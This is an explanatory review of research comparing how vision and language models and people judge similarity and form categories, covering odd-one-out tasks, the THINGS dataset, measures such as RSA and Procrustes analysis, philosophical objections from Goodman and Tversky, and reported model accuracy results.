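# Do AI models share human concepts? Similarity, categories and hierarchies in models and people

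## What it means to compare a model's concepts with people's

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers usually compare a model's concepts with people's by giving both the same simple judgment task and counting how often their answers agree. In the odd-one-out task, for example, a person or a model sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models that they and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested pick the cat, which Lampinen and Greff attribute to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

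Many triplets don't reveal a difference between people and models. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both reliably pick the cake as the odd one out. Given some lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree, so there is no shared human answer to compare with a model's. The fox, the starfish and the cat are informative because people mostly agree on the answer and the models choose a different one.

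### Concepts, representations and embeddings

A *concept* is a grouping that lets a person or a model treat different things as the same kind. Someone with the concept "cat" treats a kitten, a one-eyed tom and a drawing of either as cats. Researchers can't observe concepts directly, so they study people's concepts mostly through behaviour. With a model, they can also record internal activity. A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple units, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. The values that an input produces at a chosen layer are the model's *representation* of that input.

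A representation written as a list of numbers is called an *embedding*. One widely used, mid-sized vision network produces 768 numbers for each image. These numbers work like map coordinates, but in 768 dimensions instead of two. Each image is a point, and a picture of a sheep is much closer to a picture of another sheep than to a picture of a cake.

This makes it possible to read an odd-one-out answer from a vision model that has no notion of the task. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, do it by computing the cosine similarity of each pair in the triplet, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

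$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Researchers take the pair of images with the highest value as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. If fox and starfish score 0.6, fox and cat 0.5, and starfish and cat 0.3 (invented figures), the odd one out is the cat. "The model picks the cat" means that the angle between the model's vectors for the fox and the starfish is the smallest of the three.

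### The kinds of model

The models in this research differ in many ways, but the difference that matters most here is what their training rewards.

An *image classifier* learns from photographs that people have labelled. Training adjusts the network to label as many of them correctly as possible. The standard collection is ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG-16 is an older classifier that psychologists still use often. ViT-L is a large version of the Vision Transformer, a more recent network design that several of the other kinds of model below also use.

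*Self-supervised* vision models learn from pictures without labels. In the most common version, a program makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and the network learns to give both copies similar embeddings. Examples of self-supervised models include SimCLR and the DINO models. The first DINO learned from the same ImageNet photographs as many classifiers, but without the labels, which makes the two kinds of model easy to compare.

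*Image-text models* such as CLIP and SigLIP learn from millions of pictures paired with text. Training moves each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its own text and away from the embeddings of other pictures' text. Two photographs that look nothing alike can therefore end up with similar embeddings because people describe them in similar words.

*Word embeddings* are an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to occur around it. Researchers treat the numbers as coordinates and look for human-like structure in them, for instance by checking whether "man" lies in the same position relative to "king" as "woman" does to "queen".

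*Large language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing, and most are then trained further to follow instructions. They have embeddings too, but researchers can also ask them questions directly. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave each of 77 models the name of an item and asked which of two others was more similar to it. They preferred asking to examining embeddings because there is no general way to find which part of a language model carries its knowledge of meaning, and because people can take much the same test. Many language models now also accept images, so the distinction between language and vision models is no longer sharp.

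### Three questions that are easy to run together

The claim that a model shares a human concept can mean that it sorts items into the categories people use, that it represents items as similar when people find them alike, or that it relies on the same properties as people when it does either of these things. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

Image classifiers are the plainest case of models that match people's categories without matching their judgments of similarity. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), the source of the fox and starfish example, collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on several types of image triplet. In one type, two images came from the same class and the third from a different class, so knowing the categories was enough to answer. The classifier ViT-L matched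 the majority human choice on 93.67% of these. In another type, all three images came from different classes, and the answer depended on which classes seemed closer to each other. ViT-L matched people on 35.45% of these, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

People disagree more about such triplets, but that only partly explains why the second figure is low, because a single participant still matched the majority of the others 61.92% of the time. The self-supervised model DINOv2 reached 57.38% on the same triplets, though it did slightly worse than ViT-L on the easy ones (89.74%). The classifier had learned the categories but almost nothing about how people relate them to each other.

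The network's training explains much of this. The usual training score for a classifier depends only on how much probability the network gives to the right label. Mistaking a lizard for a fern gets the same score as mistaking it for a snake, given the same probability on "lizard", so the score doesn't directly train the network to place lizards nearer to snakes than to ferns. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a smaller classifier of the same family places lizards close to some plants and fruits, which share their texture, colour or background. The explanation also fits the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which found almost no correlation (r = 0.099) between how accurately a vision model classifies ImageNet images and how often it matches human odd-one-out choices.

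A model can also keep its categories *too* far apart. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and eight language models rated 270 everyday scenarios on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. Each scenario came with one of 15 named emotions. The broad layout of the emotions was similar for people and models. But the models put scenarios of the same emotion closer together than people did, and different emotions further apart, so the emotion could be predicted far more accurately from their ratings than from human ratings. Some of the human spread must be noise, since each scenario had fewer than four human ratings per scale on average. But some of it reflects consistent differences between raters, which reappeared when the researchers compared one half of each person's scenarios with the other (r = 0.66). The models' sharper separation would help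 them beat people on a test of telling emotions apart, but it also makes the distances between their ratings unlike those between people's.

### Right answers from the wrong properties

Whether a model relies on the same properties as people is the hardest of these things to establish, because the wrong properties can produce right answers. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a system that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Suppose that every wolf in a test set stands in snow and no dog does. The system will then sort the pictures as a person would, and pass any test of categories that uses them, even though it is detecting snow. A photograph of a husky in snow would reveal the problem, because the system would label the husky a wolf.

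Rane and colleagues connect this with an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to where a rabbit sits in the grass. The word may mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit", and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. Neural networks are in some respects an easier case than Quine's speaker, because new photographs can show wolves without snow or snow without wolves, and researchers can examine the network's internal workings.

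Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to identify the properties that underlie people's and a model's choices about which object is the odd one out. For people, they used about 4.7 million choices from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 object concepts with images. For the classifier VGG-16, they generated 20 million choices from its embeddings. They then fitted a small number of dimensions to each set separately, scoring every object on each dimension so that the scores together predicted the choices. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one was mainly visual ("round", "green"), mainly about meaning ("food-related"), a mixture, or unclear.

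Dimensions of meaning dominated the human set, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered much more in the network's. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, since the two tables of similarities between objects correlated at a moderate 0.55, and a few pairs of matching dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. Even matching dimensions didn't always group the same objects. The network had a dimension that looked like the human one for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, and some cages and mesh scored high. Animals and cages do appear in the same photographs, so this may be a milder case of the problem with the wolf and the snow. In a sizable fraction of triplets, the person and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

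Mahner and colleagues found the same bias toward visual dimensions in four networks besides VGG-16, an old network. Sorting dimensions into "visual" and "semantic" depends partly on the rater's judgment, but a separate check that replaced the raters with a text model gave a similar result. The bias was weaker in CLIP but still present.

Researchers can ask language models directly for a concept's properties. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models the instructions from two earlier studies in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as sensory and motor experience, emotion and inner states, social content, and verbal association, and checked whether each word drew the same types of answer from models as from people. The best model correlated with people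 at 0.37 in one study and 0.33 in the other, while agreement between groups of people was about 0.97 and 0.91. In the first study, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotion and inner states. People in that study had responded to German nouns, while the models were given English translations, which could explain some of the gap. Translation probably doesn't explain most of it, because the gap is large and the other study's words gave a similar result.

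The models did much better when the question named the property. When they were asked to rate how strongly a word relates to a property such as emotion or colour, the best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. The models evidently have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when answering freely. Whether that counts as sharing the concept depends on whether the criterion is what a model can report when asked about a property or what it uses when no property is named.

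*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the claim that neural networks grow more similar to one another as they scale. Even if they do, they may be converging on something other than the human concept, since Chlapanis and colleagues' models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

### Why the answer matters

Studdiford and colleagues describe how psychologists have long used neural networks as models of the mind, treating what a network learns as a stand-in for what a person knows. A network that gives humanlike answers by relying on properties people don't use would mislead psychologists about people.

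A similar problem arises when people interpret a model's internals in human terms, for example by finding a part that responds to animals and labelling it "animal". Rane and colleagues warn that even if a model's representations are arranged in a human-like way, the model may not use the concepts as a human would, and someone who trusts the label may then predict the model's behaviour wrongly.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Rane and colleagues argue that shared concepts must come before shared values. For example, a young child who thinks that the taller glass always holds more will find it hard to agree with an adult on a fair division of juice. Two more hopeful arguments also depend on shared concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners would find and use the same summaries of the world. Alignment by default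 is the idea that ordinary training may yield an AI with human values because it has already learned the relevant concepts. Both probably require agreement about properties, since a concept of human welfare that tracked only something usually found alongside welfare could fail when the two don't occur together, as in the snow example.

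## How similarity is measured, and what the measures miss

Most comparisons of models with people start from human judgments of similarity, and the result depends on how researchers collect and score those judgments. The most direct method is to show people two items and ask them to rate how alike they are, say from 1 to 7. Ratings are easy to average, but one person's 5 may be another's 3, and people may not have a particular number in mind. The number of pairs to rate also grows quickly as items are added. For example, 1,854 objects form about 1.7 million pairs.

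In the *multi-arrangement task*, people drag pictures around a computer screen until the distances between them reflect how different the pictures seem. One arrangement gives a distance for every pair on the screen. But four pictures can't all be equally far apart on a flat screen, even if they seem equally different. Participants therefore arrange several overlapping subsets, which researchers combine. The two multi-arrangement datasets that Muttenthaler and colleagues used in 2022 are much smaller than THINGS. Twenty people arranged 118 pictures for one, and another 20 arranged sets of 144 for the other.

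The odd-one-out task requires only a choice, so people don't have to rate similarity on a common scale. Each answer carries little information, though, and 1,854 objects form just over a billion triplets. The answer also depends on all three items. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Zheng and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because each third item serves as a small context and a large enough set of triplets covers many of the ways two objects can be alike.

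### THINGS and its human ceiling

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes how researchers collected the full set of odd-one-out choices. They recruited 14,025 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them ten cents for every 20 choices. They discarded about 15% of the answers for signs of carelessness, such as implausibly fast responses, which left 12,340 people and 4.70 million choices. For each choice, people saw three photographs without names. The instructions were to focus on the objects, with no explanation of what should make one the odd one out. The median answer took 2.8 seconds.

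These choices cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets, but each pair of objects appeared about eight times on average. The odd-one-out task used only one photograph of each object, although THINGS has at least 12. People making a choice about "lipstick" were therefore judging one photograph of a lipstick, including its colour.

People often disagree, so no model could match every choice. To estimate the best possible score, the researchers gave the same 1,000 triplets to many people. Suppose 15 out of 25 people pick the lipstick, 7 the milk and 3 the tomato. A model that gives one fixed answer does best by picking the lipstick, which matches 60% of the choices. The human ceiling is the average share of the most popular answer across all the repeated triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a ceiling of 67.22%, and the estimates in *THINGS-data* range from 67.7% to 68.9%.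 Since guessing gives 33.3%, a model that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

The ceiling is much higher for a single person, at an estimated 86.34% when people saw the same triplet twice. This is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that individuals have fairly stable views of their own about what is similar. The usual ceiling treats these differences between people as noise. A model that reached it would match the most popular answers in a large pool of online workers, which may not be any one worker's answers.

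### Scoring a triplet

A small invented example shows how the scoring works. Suppose that a model's embeddings have only three numbers, which happen to stand for how much something is food, how red it is and how much it is a cosmetic. The tomato is (4, 3, 0), the milk is (5, 0, 0) and the lipstick is (0, 3, 4). Each of these vectors has length 5, so the three cosines are:

$$\cos(\text{tomato}, \text{milk}) = \frac{4\cdot 5 + 3\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 0}{5\cdot 5} = 0.80$$

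$$\cos(\text{tomato}, \text{lipstick}) = \frac{4\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 4}{5\cdot 5} = 0.36$$

$$\cos(\text{milk}, \text{lipstick}) = \frac{5\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 4}{5\cdot 5} = 0$$

The tomato and the milk are the closest pair, so the model's odd one out is the lipstick. Researchers call the resulting accuracy *zero-shot* when they haven't fitted anything to human choices.

Accuracy doesn't register how close the decision was. The lipstick would also be the odd one out if the tomato scored 0.80 with the milk and 0.79 with the lipstick. To keep that information, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

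$$P(\text{lipstick is odd}) = \frac{e^{0.80}}{e^{0.80} + e^{0.36} + e^{0}} \approx 0.48$$

The same calculation gives 0.31 for the milk and 0.21 for the tomato. These probabilities depend heavily on the scale of the similarities. Cosines never exceed 1, which keeps the probabilities fairly close together. If we skip the division by the lengths and use the plain dot products (20, 9 and 0), the lipstick's probability rises above 0.9999, though the pairs stay in the same order.

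The score also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. For classifiers, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried both the final layer and the one before it, and reported whichever matched people better.

### Comparing whole sets of similarities

Ratings and arrangements give a similarity for each pair of items, so researchers can compare a whole table of human similarities with a model's. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) does this by correlating the two:

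$$\text{RSA} = \rho\left(\{S^{H}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{S^{M}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

Here $S^{H}_{ij}$ is the similarity of items *i* and *j* for people, $S^{M}_{ij}$ is their similarity for the model, and $\rho$ is a correlation coefficient. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the similarities. If people's similarities for the three pairs above were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the model would get a perfect score, even though people would find the tomato almost as similar to the lipstick as to the milk.

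Standard RSA also weights every number in the embedding equally. A model could match people's arrangement of objects in 50 of its 768 numbers and still score badly because of the other 718.

A *learned linear transform* deals with this by reweighting and mixing the numbers before comparing them. Researchers multiply each embedding $x_i$ by a matrix $W$, so that the similarity of two items becomes

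$$S_{ij} = (Wx_i)^{\top}(Wx_j).$$

They choose the $W$ that makes the human choices most probable, with a penalty on large entries:

$$\min_W\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p_s + \lambda\|W\|_2^2$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of the human choice in triplet $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For an embedding of 768 numbers, $W$ has nearly 590,000 entries, enough to fit a great many accidents in the data. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore test the transform on objects that they kept out of the fitting.

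A good score after this step shows that the information is in the embedding and easy to extract, but not that the model weights it as people do, because the weights came from the human choices. In the invented example, a suitable $W$ could shrink the food number until the tomato was grouped with the lipstick.

*Procrustes analysis* allows much less adjustment. It takes two sets of points, one for people and one for the model, and rotates, resizes and shifts the model's set until it lies as close as possible to the human one. The score is the share of the variation in the human points that the adjusted model points account for:

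$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{s,Q,t}\sum_i \|h_i - (sQm_i + t)\|^2}{\sum_i \|h_i - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the human and model points for item *i*, $\bar{h}$ is the average human point, $Q$ is the rotation, $s$ the scaling and $t$ the shift. Procrustes can't stretch one direction more than another, so it can't correct a model that gives colour too much weight. It also rotates the points freely, so it doesn't test whether the individual axes match. A model with a single axis for food could score the same as one that spreads food over ten.

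Studdiford and colleagues turned 35,000 answers from each of 77 language models into a 30-dimensional embedding of 128 THINGS objects, then used the Procrustes score. RSA results from the same answers correlated highly with the Procrustes scores, so in this study the choice of formula made little difference to which models looked most human.

### Recovering dimensions from choices

The human points in that comparison came from *sparse positive similarity embedding* (SPoSE), the method Zheng and colleagues introduced for inferring embeddings from human choices. Every object starts with a list of random numbers. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability of each choice follows from the similarities as in the lipstick example. A program then adjusts all the lists together to make the human choices as probable as possible.

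Two constraints make the result readable. No number may be negative, and the program pays a penalty for the sum of all the numbers:

$$\min_{x \ge 0}\ -\sum_{s}\log p_s + \lambda\sum_i\sum_f x_{if}$$

where $x_{if}$ is the score of object *i* on dimension *f*. Without the constraints, the choices couldn't settle what the dimensions are. Rotating all the points together leaves every dot product unchanged, so countless sets of axes would predict the choices equally well. With them, most objects score close to zero on most dimensions, and people can guess what a dimension is about by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

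Zheng and colleagues had 1.45 million choices. They started with 90 dimensions, and the penalty pushed many of them almost to zero, leaving 49. The typical object scored above zero on 14 of these. The embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, where the ceiling was 67.3%. To see whether it captured more than broad categories, they also tested it on 48 objects from 48 different categories, after refitting it without any triplet that contained two of them. Accuracy fell to 59.2%, but the predicted similarities of the 48 objects still correlated with the human ones at 0.90.

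Some dimensions are categories, such as animals. Others describe use or material, and *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) lists "can tie", "flammable" and "made of metal or wood" as examples. According to the same paper, SPoSE's developers hypothesize that such short judgments contain so much information because people comparing two objects think of the situations in which they might find or use them.

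The number of dimensions depends on the data and the method, so it shouldn't be read as a fact about the mind. With the full 4.70 million choices, SPoSE yields 66 dimensions instead of 49, with about the same accuracy. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) applies a different method to the full set and needs only 35 dimensions to predict 63.97% of choices, compared with 64.12% for SPoSE. *VICE* (2022), which presents a successor to SPoSE, reports that predictions rely mostly on 6 to 11 dominant dimensions for each object.

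The individual dimensions seem to be more stable than their number. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fitting from different random starts, an average of about 39 dimensions in one run had a close match in another. There is also some evidence that people can use such dimensions. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, 21 people who knew nothing about the method rated 20 videos of actions on 28 SPoSE dimensions, each shown only through example videos. The similarities computed from their ratings correlated with SPoSE's at 0.78. But being able to place a video on a scale doesn't prove that people use that scale when they judge similarity, and the test was on actions, not objects.

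### Objections to similarity as distance

All of these measures assume that two things have a definite degree of similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked that assumption in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He argued that any two things share some property but never all of them. If one shared property is enough for similarity, everything is similar to everything else, and if all properties must be shared, no two things are similar.

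Counting shared properties doesn't help either. If belonging to any possible group of objects counts as a property, then in a world of *n* objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties, so a tomato shares as many with a telephone as with another tomato. To get a different answer, we have to decide that some properties matter more than others, and for Goodman that depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may group bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination. Once we specify the property, we no longer need to mention similarity, because "similar in being red" just means that both things are red.

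Another of Goodman's examples shows a limit of RSA. One disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is common to all three. In a second set, the discs are red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green. Each pair again shares one colour, so the table of pairwise similarities is the same, but all three discs share red. RSA couldn't tell the two sets apart, even though the concept "partly red" covers all of the second set and only two discs in the first.

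In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) made a more specific case against treating similarity as a distance. A distance has to satisfy three rules: everything is equally close to itself, A is as far from B as B is from A, and the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Tversky argued that human judgments break or strain all three. How often people recognise two identical items as the same depends on the item. People judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea, and an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all.

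Cosine similarity has the same limits. Every item has a cosine of 1 with itself, and swapping two items doesn't change their cosine. Angles also obey the triangle inequality, which means the angle between two items can't exceed the sum of their angles to a third. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.9, and Cuba and Russia do too, then Jamaica and Russia can't have a cosine below 0.62. Tversky thought the example of these three countries cast doubt on the triangle inequality without refuting it, and he considered the evidence against symmetry much stronger.

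His alternative, the *contrast model*, treats each object as a set of features. The similarity of *a* to *b* is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a group of features is. The three terms stand for the features that *a* and *b* share, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has. Asymmetry appears when $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so that the features of the item under discussion count for more. Suppose that North Korea and China share features worth 5, that North Korea has others worth 1 and China others worth 4, and that $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, while that of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

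The odd-one-out task can't reveal this kind of asymmetry, because it presents three items side by side and none is the standard for the others. A symmetric measure therefore misses little in the THINGS data. SPoSE's dot product resembles a special case of the contrast model in which only shared features count.

Context is a more serious problem for the task, because a fixed embedding gives each pair the same similarity whatever else is present. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found a cycle in people's judgments that no fixed set of similarities can produce. People reliably judged a target to be more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and yet more similar to C than to A.

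### Letting context change the weights

One reply to Goodman is that similarity has consequences that researchers can measure. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that when people or animals have learned a response to one thing, the probability that they extend it to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between the two in a psychological space:

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

where *d* is the distance and *k* sets how fast the curve falls. Researchers fit the distances to the behaviour, so some agreement is built in. But curves of much the same shape turned up for things as different as colours and speech sounds, which would be a strange coincidence if similarity were as arbitrary as Goodman's argument suggests.

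Shepard's law doesn't explain why the distances change with context. Robert Nosofsky's work from 1986 does more to answer that objection. As Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) recount in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, he showed that geometric similarity fits human judgments very well if the weights of the dimensions can vary with the context. In its simplest form, the distance is

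$$d_{ij} = \sum_f w_f\,|x_{if} - x_{jf}|$$

where $w_f$ is the weight of dimension *f*. Location has a large weight when people compare Jamaica with Cuba, and politics has a large weight when they compare Cuba with Russia. The distances obey the rules within each context, and the trouble arises only from mixing distances from different contexts. Asymmetry needs a further assumption, for instance that the weights depend on which item comes first. There is also a danger that weights chosen after the fact could fit almost any judgment, so a fair test has to fix them in advance.

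Born and colleagues ran a test of this kind on vision models. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets, each with the two chosen pictures and one of the six that the person had passed over. The central picture served as the context. They then trained a small network to produce a matrix $A_c$ from the embedding of the context picture *c*, and computed the similarity of two other pictures as

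$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is an adjusted embedding of picture *i*. If $A_c$ changes nothing, this is simply a cosine. In the invented example, a context that cut the weight of food to a quarter would lower the similarity of tomato and milk from 0.80 to 0.20. The tomato and the lipstick would stay at 0.36, so the milk would become the odd one out.

In one of their real examples, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog, since the other two are vehicles. With a deer as the context, the person picked the canoe, and so did the context-sensitive model. Across six vision models, adding context raised accuracy on new trials by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points over a version with a fitted transform but no context. One version of DINOv2, for example, went from 59.8% to 68.7%. (The "up to 15%" in the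 paper's abstract is a relative gain, not a difference in percentage points.)

The gain is real but somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because some improvement was almost inevitable once the model received the central picture. People in the original experiment were looking for pictures that resembled that one, not for an odd one out, and the version without context never received it. The conversion also assumes that two pictures similar to the central one are similar to each other, but Goodman's discs show that this need not hold in the same respect. Because $A_c$ is symmetric in *i* and *j*, it still cannot represent Tversky's asymmetries.

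### When the measures disagree

If similarity depends on the task, a model's score on one task may not carry over to another. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* with two tasks that people had to learn by trial and error. In one, each of 91 people assigned 120 pictures to one of two dinosaurs and was told after each choice whether it was right. The correct answer depended on a single SPoSE dimension, which was how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures for a reward that depended on one of the same dimensions. No picture came up twice, so people had to generalise.

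Demircan and colleagues then took embeddings from 86 models. For each model, they trained a simple linear learner on the pictures and feedback from the earlier trials, and used its prediction for the next picture to predict what the person would choose. Their measure of alignment is how much better this works than guessing:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $L$ is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices, a penalty that grows when the choices people made had low predicted probabilities. A model scores well only if its learner tends to be right and wrong where people are.

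Demircan and colleagues compared the models' scores on these learning tasks with their scores on five existing measures:

| Existing measure | Correlation with alignment on the learning tasks |
|---|---|
| THINGS accuracy after a learned linear transform | 0.61 |
| Zero-shot THINGS accuracy | 0.54 |
| Another set of similarity judgments | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained choices between two images | no correlation found |
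| ClickMe | −0.48 |

The correlation of 0.54 with zero-shot THINGS accuracy is low given how much the two measures have in common. They use the same collection of pictures, and the rules that people had to learn came from the THINGS choices. Many models must still rank quite differently on the two measures.

ClickMe records which parts of a picture people consider important for recognising the object, and a model scores well if it relies on the same parts. Models that scored well tended to be worse at predicting how people learned. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people on which pixels matter may conflict with matching them on meaning. The correlation doesn't establish this, because the 86 models also differ in training data, size and design, and a single family of models that did well on one measure and badly on the other could account for much of it. Whatever the cause, someone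 looking for the most human-like of these models would tend to choose differently depending on which of the two measures they used.

Studdiford and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they used a different formula on the same task. Using a different task, however, can reverse the results. The claim that a model "is aligned" with people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the items, just as Goodman thought "is similar" was incomplete on its own. A model could reach the THINGS ceiling and still learn a new category differently from a person, or recognise the objects from parts of the picture that people don't use.

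## How well vision models predict human similarity judgments

Early comparisons of modern vision networks with people used similarity ratings and found a partial match, which a simple adjustment improved. For *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) collected ten similarity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, for every pair of 120 animal photographs. They then computed similarity scores for three image classifiers by taking the dot product of each classifier's embeddings of the two photographs. VGG-16's scores accounted for 43% of the variation in the human ratings (R² = 0.43), and the other two classifiers' scores accounted for 32% and 35%. Hand-designed image features from before deep learning accounted for under 1%.

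VGG-16 placed zebras near other zebras, but it lost most of the broad divisions between kinds of animal that showed up in people's ratings. To correct this, Peterson and colleagues gave each number in the embedding its own weight:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is the *k*-th number in the embedding of picture *i*, and $w_k$ is its weight. They chose the weights that best predicted the ratings, with a penalty on large weights because VGG-16 has 4,096 numbers to adjust. R² rose to 0.84 for VGG-16 and to 0.69 and 0.72 for the others, and the broad divisions reappeared.

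Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, extended the method to six sets of 120 pictures, with more than 1,200 raters. VGG-16 was again the best network:

| Pictures | Agreement among people | R² before reweighting | R² after | R² after, on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
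| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Mixed objects | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The "after" column gives results for pairs that Peterson and colleagues kept out of the fitting. But each picture belongs to 119 pairs, so most of the pictures in those pairs had already influenced the weights. The next column gives results only for pictures that were never used in the fitting. On average, R² rises from 0.37 to 0.68 for the held-out pairs, but only to 0.49 for the unused pictures. For automobiles, most of the apparent gain disappears when the pictures are new.

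Weights fitted to one kind of object also worked poorly on other kinds. Weights from the fruit pictures gave an R² of 0.14 on animals, and weights from the animals gave 0.02 on furniture. In all 30 such combinations, the weights did worse than no reweighting. Fitting one set of weights to all six image sets together worked better, raising R² from 0.30 to 0.60. Peterson and colleagues also report R² values of 0.53 to 0.63 when weights from five image sets predicted the sixth. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, since the value for fruit (0.63) is far higher than the 0.36 that weights fitted to fruit pictures achieved on new fruit pictures.

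The poor transfer may occur because people pay attention to different properties in different contexts. The features that separate fruit from trucks are useful to the classifier but not to someone comparing two pieces of fruit. Peterson and colleagues compare their weights to this kind of attention, but they also give a more mundane explanation, that pictures of fruit provide little information about how to weight features that matter only for furniture.

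It isn't clear that the weights have any psychological meaning. *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (2020) points out that rescaling single features makes most sense if each feature means something psychologically, and a network's individual features need not. The 2017 study also allowed negative weights, which make two pictures count as *less* alike when both score high on the same feature.

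Still, the adjusted similarities also helped predict how well people learn new groups of pictures. Peterson and colleagues used a program to sort new pictures into two, three or four groups by either the original or the adjusted similarities, then asked 1,440 people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned the groups based on the adjusted similarities more accurately.

### Training matters more than design

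Muttenthaler and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2022, with more than 70 networks and 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from an earlier release of THINGS. They scored each network before and after fitting a linear transform, which allows more adjustment than Peterson and colleagues' weights. These are some of the results, on a scale where guessing gives 33.3% and the human ceiling is 67.22%:

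| Network | What it learned from | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, with labels | 52.09 | 55.86 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with labels | 50.89 | 55.97 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, without labels | 47.28 | 56.37 |
| Barlow Twins | ImageNet, without labels | 42.44 | 50.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, with labels | 38.31 | 50.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection | 44.62 | 56.49 |
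| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with text | 46.71 | 60.64 |
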